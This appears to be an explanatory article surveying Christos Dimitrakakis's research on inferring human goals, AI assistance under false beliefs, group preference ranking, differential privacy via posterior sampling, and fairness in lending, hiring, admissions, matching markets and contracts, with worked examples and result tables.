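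In a small maze with three goals and squares of lava, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds. Neither repeated demonstrations in one maze nor demonstrations in random mazes revealed all the goals. The researchers then tested continuous control, using a maze and three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). Each method learned from 50 demonstrations, and the table shows its score in ten new variants of each task, where 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

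| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments helped in most cases. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and with Swimmer, but with the other two bodies the differences between careful and random choice were within the margin of error. Unusually, copying worked best with Swimmer, apparently because changes to the body and to gravity hardly affected the copied policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the underlying inference was unstable and that the computation grows with the square of the number of rounds.

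### Helping someone who misjudges the world

Knowing what a person wants isn't enough to help them if they disagree with the AI about how to get it. For example, a driver and an AI might share control of a car. They have the same goal, to arrive quickly and safely, but the driver overestimates the danger of the fast lane and keeps overriding the AI to leave that lane.

In *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues modelled this as a game in which both players receive the same reward but hold different beliefs about the transition probabilities. The AI's beliefs are correct, and it also knows what the person believes. It commits to a policy at the start, and the person then plays the best response according to their own beliefs. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

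A naive AI plays its half of the ideal joint plan and assumes the person will do the rest. The main theorem gives a condition for doing better. Let Δ be what the AI could gain by switching to the best reply to the person's actual behaviour, if the person didn't react. The person may well react, so the AI mixes the two policies and keeps enough of the naive one that the person has no reason to change. Its gain over the naive policy is then at least

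Δ − *γD*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *γ*)<sup>2</sup> + (*δ*/2)(*D*<sub>1</sub>/*D*<sub>2</sub>).

Here *γ* is the discount factor, *D*<sub>1</sub> measures how much the two AI policies actually differ in their effects, and *D*<sub>2</sub> measures how much the person thinks they differ. *δ* is how strongly the person prefers their current response to the next best one. The AI can therefore help most when its change of policy looks minor to the person.

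The guarantee is weak in practice. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, the middle term is 380 times *D*<sub>1</sub>, while the total reward cannot exceed 20. The bound is positive only if the two policies have almost the same effects or the person barely notices the difference. In the published NIPS reviews of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), one reviewer found it hard to tell whether the bounds are non-trivial, and another got no sense of how tight they are.

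Finding the best policy is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The person's current action depends on what the AI has committed to do later, so the usual method of solving each state separately can fail. Dimitrakakis and colleagues used an approximate version of that method, which works backwards from the last step.

They tested it in two simulations where the person could override the AI but incurred a penalty each time. One was a highway with lanes of different speed and risk. In the other, the players had to find food while keeping a shelter from collapsing. An AI that allowed for the person's false beliefs did considerably better than the naive AI, and better than a person in full control. When the penalty was small, the naive AI did worse than having no AI, because the person kept overriding it and the penalties added up.

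Results also moved closer to the ideal as the penalty for overriding the AI increased. That follows from the assumption that the AI is right. If the AI were the one with the wrong model, a higher penalty would do harm, and the experiments don't cover this case.

The conclusion describes the framework as a model of "value-alignment problems", although the two players have the same values from the start and differ only in their beliefs. The acknowledgements list the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, among five funding sources, without identifying which author or part of the work it supported.

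### Learning the goal while helping

The helper in that game already knows the reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) instead studies a game where both partners understand the world but only the human knows the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had defined a similar game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with a human and a robot who receive the same payoff, but they concentrated on a human who demonstrates first and a robot that acts afterwards. In the 2021 paper, both act at the same time, so the learner affects the behaviour it is trying to interpret.

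In each episode of the game, the learner commits to a policy, the human sees it and responds, and the learner then observes either the human's whole policy or only the actions taken. By committing to a policy, the learner in effect chooses an environment for the human, an idea the group developed further in its work on environment design.

The main theorem assumes that the human always responds optimally and that the learner can create any transition probabilities for them. There is then a policy for the learner to which the human's response reveals the true reward function, up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, neither of which changes which policy is best. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the learner's policy, which depends on the unknown reward, but it implies that the learner can check any particular guess in a single episode.

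Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about the learner's power "very strong" and offer an algorithm that doesn't need it. It keeps every reward function consistent with the human's responses so far, picks one, plays the best policy for it and rules out any that the next response contradicts. Its average regret falls to zero if the human is optimal and every reward function that leads to a bad joint plan also predicts a response that the human can contradict.

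The researchers again used the softmax model and sampled from a posterior to handle humans who make mistakes. Planning is harder in this case because the best policy can depend on where the episode starts.

In one of their experiments, a learner and a simulated human move a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards. At each step, the learner unlocks two doors without knowing where the rewards are, and the human chooses the direction. After a few episodes, the learner had much lower regret than one that had seen only the response to a single random policy. The same happened in random MDPs with 200 states. When the simulated human made mistakes, seeing more of its responses to one policy helped, but seeing its responses to new policies helped much more.

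### Ranking what a group wants

A system that serves a group has to combine conflicting preferences. In *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, George and Dimitrakakis (2023) asked how to do this without making everyone rank every option. A Kemeny ranking has the least total disagreement with people's preferences, summed over all pairs of options. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C and two thirds prefer B to C, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with one third of people on each of the three pairs. Its total disagreement is therefore 1, compared with 2 for the reverse ranking.

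Their learner repeatedly picks a pair of options and asks a random person which is better. They prove that when people are almost evenly split, small errors in the estimated percentages can reverse the whole ranking. But the wrong ranking then displeases barely more people than the right one, so they aim for low disagreement rather than the exact order.

George and Dimitrakakis's basic algorithm needs 1,199 answers about each of the ten pairs, almost 12,000 in all, to get within 1 point of the best score for five options with 95% confidence. If each person has a consistent ranking, the learner can skip some of these questions. For example, when 10% prefer A to B and 20% prefer B to C, at most 30% can prefer A to C. George and Dimitrakakis use such limits to narrow the estimates and decide what to ask next. They compared their methods on synthetic data.

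In 2025 Dimitrakakis also worked on inferring the intrinsic rewards of agents in multi-agent systems. In these systems, an agent's behaviour reflects what it expects the others to do as well as what it wants.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All methods that infer rewards from behaviour rely on some link between what people want and what they do. Suppose the person at the drinks machine wants tea but has mixed up the buttons. After three presses of the coffee button, a learner with *η* = 1 assigns a 99.8% probability to their preferring coffee, and further presses raise it. Estimating *η* doesn't solve this, because the softmax model allows for random mistakes but not for a person who reliably picks the worse option.

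The best answer to this in Dimitrakakis's own work is the 2011 prior on optimality. Suppose the learner has become certain that the person always presses the coffee button, which is ideal for a coffee lover but gives a tea lover a loss of 2. Under an exponential prior with rate 1, there is a 14% probability that the person tolerates a loss of 2 or more, in which case they could prefer either drink. Splitting that probability evenly leaves about 7% for tea, however many presses follow. If the person prefers tea, the learner still guesses wrong, but it keeps some doubt, and the amount depends on a prior that somebody has to choose.

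Environment design doesn't remove the problem, because it assumes that the expert understands each new environment and acts nearly optimally in it. The helper-AI model does represent false beliefs, but it assumes the AI knows both those beliefs and the reward. Dimitrakakis and his co-authors list estimating the person's beliefs as future work. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments in which the AI could help even when what it assumed about the person's beliefs was inaccurate.

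None of these papers infers a person's goals and false beliefs together, which is difficult because either can lead to the same choice. Other researchers have tried to infer both. In the simulations of *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant that knew neither the person's reward function nor their biases gave better advice when it inferred both rather than the reward function alone. *More Than Irrational* (2025) also has the assistant infer hidden traits of a person with biased beliefs. It penalizes the assistant for intervening, whereas in the helper-AI experiments the penalty falls on the person.

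### Human feedback for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human feedback. Usually, people compare two answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts their choices. The standard formula for these predictions is again a softmax. If one answer has a reward of 2 and the other 0, it predicts that people will choose the first with probability 0.88. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. If people reliably prefer answers that merely sound right, the reward model will score those answers highly, as if they were what people want.

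The main difference is that the evidence comes from people judging finished answers instead of demonstrating the task. Developers also commonly fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, which is closer to the pooled model of 2011 than to the one that gave each teacher a separate reward function. Dimitrakakis doesn't appear to have published on human feedback for language models, as no title on his dblp page up to early 2026 mentions it.

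## What does he say about privacy and fairness in automated decisions?

A system that learns from people holds data about them, and organisations may use the system to decide who gets a loan or a university place. Dimitrakakis studies the privacy of such data and the fairness of such decisions, using the Bayesian approach from his reinforcement learning research.

### When a random draw is private enough

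Removing names from a dataset doesn't protect the people in it. An outsider who already knows most of the records may be able to work out the rest from published results. Differential privacy limits what this outsider can learn. A randomised method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *y* that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs *B*,

P(*B* | *x*) ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> P(*B* | *y*) + *δ*.

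When *δ* is 0, one record changes any probability by at most a factor of e<sup>*ε*</sup>, which is 1.11 for *ε* = 0.1 and 2.72 for *ε* = 1.

The usual way to protect privacy is to add random noise to the results. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, asked whether Bayesian inference can be private without added noise. In their scheme, a statistician calculates the posterior from the sensitive data, draws a few parameter values from it at random, and answers every question using only those draws. An outsider can ask as many questions as they like without learning more than the draws reveal.

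This works if changing one record changes the likelihood of the data only slightly, whatever the parameter value. If the log-likelihood changes by at most *L*, one draw is differentially private with *ε* = 2*L*. The factor of 2 arises because the record affects both the likelihood of each parameter value and the average likelihood that Bayes' rule divides by.

Suppose a survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and the statistician considers four possible shares of "yes" in the population: 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Changing one answer multiplies the likelihood by at most 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the guarantee for one draw is a factor of 4², or 16. If the statistician considers only 40% and 60%, the guarantee improves to 1.5², or 2.25, but the answer will be wrong if the true share is 80%. More draws make the answers more accurate, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/√*N* for *N* draws, but they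 also increase *ε*. With ten draws, the factor of 2.25 becomes more than 3,000.

The guarantee doesn't hold for any finite *ε* if the statistician also allows a share of 0%. A single "yes" would rule that value out, so drawing it reveals that nobody said yes.

Dimitrakakis and his co-authors offer a weaker condition for such models, in which the prior may include extreme values but must give them very little probability. The guarantee then limits the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. For one changed record, the limit is √(*C*(1 + 2*L*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*c*)/2), where *L*<sub>0</sub> and *c* are positive numbers that describe the prior, and *C*, the ratio of the highest likelihood to the average one, is at least 1. The limit is therefore always above 0.7. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this guarantee rules out very little, and the stricter condition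 is the useful one.

Researchers are still working on the question. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites this work and two related papers of his.

### Fairness when the facts are uncertain

Many definitions of fairness refer to facts the decision maker doesn't have, such as who would repay a loan. *Bayesian Fairness* (Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses a condition called balance. A decision rule is balanced if, among people with the same true outcome, the decision doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. If a lender approves 90% of the men who would repay, it must also approve 90% of the women who would.

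Calibration, a rival condition, requires that among people who get the same decision, the outcome does not depend on the sensitive attribute. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another. If a lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't in both groups, it satisfies balance. But 95% of its borrowers from the first group repay, compared with 82% from the second, so it fails calibration. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2016 that the two conditions conflict in this way. Dimitrakakis and his co-authors extend the proof to their own definitions, except in cases such as when decisions are perfect or outcomes are unrelated to the attribute.

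They chose balance because it is always achievable, if only by ignoring everything about the applicant and deciding at random. The difficulty is that a rule may be balanced under one model of the world and not under another. Sometimes only a rule that ignores the applicant is balanced under every model the decision maker considers possible. They therefore penalise unfairness instead of forbidding it, and look for the policy *π* that maximises

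(1 − *λ*) E[*u*] − *λ* E[*f*].

Here *u* is the decision maker's utility, *f* is the deviation from balance and *λ* is the weight on fairness. The important step is to calculate *f* separately under each possible model and then average the results using the posterior.

Averaging the models before checking fairness can hide unfairness. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a savings account and considers two models equally likely. Among people who would repay, 70% of men and 50% of women have an account under one model, and the figures are reversed under the other. In the averaged model, 60% of each group have an account, so the rule looks fair. But it is unfair under both models, and the lender doesn't know whether it disadvantages men or women.

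The researchers compared the two approaches on artificial data and on ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, which covers criminal defendants in the United States. The task was to predict from prior convictions and age whether a person would reoffend within two years, with sex and race as the sensitive attributes. They used 6,000 records for training and 1,214 for testing. The approaches did equally well when fairness had no weight, but the Bayesian approach did better when it had some.

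In a further test, the decision maker learned the outcome only for people it released. The Bayesian approach then did better even when fairness had no weight, apparently because the decisions affected what the system could learn. The planning was short-sighted, however, because choosing decisions for the long-term value of the information they provide takes too much computation.

The paper gives these results as curves without exact scores. The test set is also small, which the researchers acknowledge is a particular problem when measuring fairness. The data have 12 combinations of sensitive attributes and 141 combinations of the other features, which makes 1,692 possible types of person, more than the number of test records.

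### A chance in proportion to ability

In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017), Liu, Radanovic, Dimitrakakis and two co-authors studied an employer who repeatedly chooses which of several groups to hire from and gradually learns how good each group's candidates are. In their example, candidates from group 1 always have a quality of 1. Candidates from group 2 have a quality of 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.8. An employer who wants the highest average always hires from group 1, although group 2 has the better candidate 40% of the time.

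Calibrated fairness requires the employer to choose each group with the probability that its candidate is the best, which is 60% for one group and 40% for the other here. This lowers the average quality of the people hired from 1 to 0.92, but a group with a slightly lower average can still be chosen.

The researchers also wanted groups with similar distributions of quality to have similar chances. That condition alone is too weak, because an employer could meet it by choosing at random or even by favouring the weaker of two very different groups.

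An employer who is still learning can't know the right probabilities, so the researchers measure fairness regret, the total amount by which groups' chances fall short of what calibration requires. Always choosing group 1 adds 0.4 to this regret in every round. Their algorithm first chooses groups at random until it has enough data on each. It then draws a possible quality distribution for each group from the posterior, simulates one candidate from each, and chooses the group with the best simulated candidate.

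When each candidate is either good or bad, fairness regret over *T* rounds with *k* groups grows no faster than (*kT*)<sup>2/3</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves when the number of rounds increases eightfold. The researchers leave for future work the question of how much quality the employer gives up while learning.

### Merit as a contribution to the group

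Choosing a whole group is harder, because a person's value can depend on who else is in it. Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, define merit as a person's expected marginal contribution. This is how much the expected utility would rise if the decision maker always included that person and otherwise kept the same selection policy. In symbols, for person *i*, policy *π* and utility *U*, it is

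∑<sub>*a*</sub> *π*(*a*) [*U*(*a* + *i*) − *U*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all possible selections *a*.

In their example, Alice and Bob together are worth 2, Alice and Carlos are worth 1, Carlos and David are worth 1, and every other selection is worth nothing. The Shapley value, a standard game-theory measure that ignores the selection policy, is the same for Bob and Carlos. But no sensible employer would choose David over Alice. If the employer never selects David without Alice and treats all other selections alike, Bob's contribution is 1/12 and Carlos's is −1/12.

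They call a policy meritocratic if it meets two conditions. Anyone with a better chance of selection than another person must be at least as useful in that person's place, and always including any one extra person must not raise the expected utility. Choosing the best group with certainty always meets both conditions. Choosing Carlos and David with certainty also meets them, although Alice and Bob are worth twice as much, because no single addition or replacement improves the pair. The definition therefore covers only changes of one person at a time.

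The researchers tested these ideas on Norwegian university admissions. They built a simulator from the 2017 to 2020 application and exam records of one five-year master's programme. In each of five repetitions, a simulated faculty learned from 5,000 past students, then chose among 200 new applicants. Its objective rewarded good results in three compulsory courses, with diminishing returns in each, and subtracted 0.05 for each student admitted. If all applicants were identical and their grades certain, the best choice would be to admit 60.

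With no other constraints, methods that decided on each applicant separately had the highest utility and were close to meritocratic. A single admission formula based on school grades had much lower utility and often favoured applicants who contributed less. The researchers then required men's and women's chances of admission to be within 10 percentage points of each other. That lowered the utility of every method except random selection, and increased the number or severity of cases in which a less useful applicant had the better chance.

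### When definitions of fairness conflict

One objection is that the definitions cannot all be right, because they recommend different decisions. Balance conflicts with calibration, and equal chances for men and women can conflict with merit. In the earlier example, always hiring from group 1 counts as meritocratic but violates calibrated fairness in every round.

Dimitrakakis and his co-authors mostly accept the conflict and try to measure it. In *Bayesian Fairness* they conclude that a practitioner has to choose between balance and calibration, and the decision maker sets *λ* according to how much utility fairness is worth. In the admissions study, Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a "philosophical and quantitative tension" between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. They don't conclude that merit should take priority, and they note that group constraints may be needed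 to give a minority educational opportunities, for instance if mixed groups do badly and the faculty would otherwise admit only the majority.

This reply leaves the choice of values to someone else and doesn't address errors in the measure of merit. In the admissions study, the researchers take the faculty's goals and the predicted grades as given, and they explicitly set aside bias in the predictive model. If the predictions underrate some applicants, the calculated contributions will too.

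### Repeated decisions, markets and contracts

His more recent work at Neuchâtel deals with decisions that change over time or depend on several parties. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis, 2025) extends the admissions problem to several years. In a simulator based on real admissions data, policies that the university updated each year had substantially higher utility than fixed ones, especially when admitting a student was expensive. Neural networks did better than simpler models and kept "favorable fairness properties over time".

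In a matching market, people on both sides have preferences, and a platform has to find a stable matching. If everyone's preferences are known, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm finds one. One side makes offers in order of preference, and each person on the other side provisionally keeps the best offer so far. This produces the best stable matching for the side that makes the offers. In *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty*, Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis (2025) asked how to find that matching when the side making the offers has to learn its preferences by trying out partners.

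Their main example, here with interns and firms, shows how one person's mistake can harm others:

| Intern | Preferences | Firm | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | 3, 1, 2 |

With correct preferences, all three interns get their first choice. But if intern 3 wrongly believes that firm A is better than firm C, intern 3 applies to A and displaces intern 1, who goes to B and displaces intern 2. Intern 2 then goes to A and displaces intern 3, who ends up at C anyway. Intern 3's mistake leaves interns 1 and 2 with their second choices.

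If the platform uses only matchings that might be stable, it will never correct the mistake, because intern 3 works at C in all of them and never tries A. It has to place intern 3 at A at least sometimes, even when the matching is known to be unstable, which disadvantages the people in those trial placements. Athanasopoulos and his co-authors acknowledge that such "unfair" matchings may be undesirable in some applications.

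The number of rounds of matching needed can be large. The simplest method tries every pair equally often. With 20 people on each side, a smallest difference of 0.05 between any two partners on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 10% tolerance for error, its formula requires 143,800 rounds. This might be feasible for short online tasks, but not for jobs. Better methods stop testing pairs once their order is clear, or ignore partners whom a person ranks below their eventual match. In simulations these methods needed far fewer rounds, and every method always found the right matching. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (2026) cites the paper and studies the case where neither side knows its preferences.

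Contracts raise a different problem because the party that sets the terms also profits from them. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies a principal that offers all agents the same share of what they produce. The agents differ in skill, which the principal cannot see, and they can refuse the contract. The principal maximises its own profit minus *λ* times the variance in wealth among all parties, including itself.

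The objective has to include the profit, because a principal who cared only about equality could leave everyone equally poor by offering terms that nobody would accept.

The researchers tested this in two games with two agents each. In the Coin Game, agents collect coins, and those of their own colour are worth more. In Gather-Trade-Build, they collect resources to sell or build houses. Equality in the table is 1 minus the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, so an equality of 1 means everyone has the same wealth.

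| Game | Contract | Total wealth | Equality | Wealth of the poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | Highest profit for the principal | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Coin Game | Fixed share of two thirds | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Coin Game | Inequality penalty, *λ* = 1 | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | Highest profit for the principal | 134.5 | 0.854 | 17.7 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | Fixed share of two thirds | 180.7 | 0.917 | 38.3 |
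| Gather-Trade-Build | Inequality penalty, *λ* = 0.1 | 306.4 | 0.913 | 75.5 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | Inequality penalty, *λ* = 1 | 152.3 | 0.922 | 33.1 |

In the Coin Game, the purely selfish principal paid so little that production collapsed. The penalty led to almost equal wealth without reducing the total, which supports the researchers' claim that fairness need not reduce efficiency. The results from the larger game are less clear. A small penalty produced by far the most wealth but no more equality than a fixed share, and the results varied widely between the five training runs. With a larger penalty, equality rose slightly, but both the total wealth and the poorest party's wealth were lower than with a fixed share.

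### What he tells students and the public

Dimitrakakis briefly states his position in Chalmers' *Fair decision making*, an undated description of a student project he supervised. He writes that colleges should select on merit, but that fairness may also require taking into account that "certain communities are inherently disadvantaged". In his view, lenders may consider whether applicants can repay, but society must ensure that lenders don't "unduly discriminate against socially vulnerable groups". He adds that uncertainty can make some notions of fairness impossible to satisfy.

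His autumn 2022 course at the University of Bern, *Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, treats privacy and fairness as parts of one subject. The syllabus begins with anonymity and differential privacy, moves on to balance, calibration, merit and similar treatment for similar people, and ends with reproducibility. The course materials are in a public repository named "ml-society-science".

He comes closest to policy advice in the Norwegian admissions study, where he and his co-authors suggest that the poor results of a single formula may matter to "policy makers that create formulaic decision rules". The project description and the syllabus are about privacy and fairness in particular decisions, and neither contains an opinion on the risks of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it.
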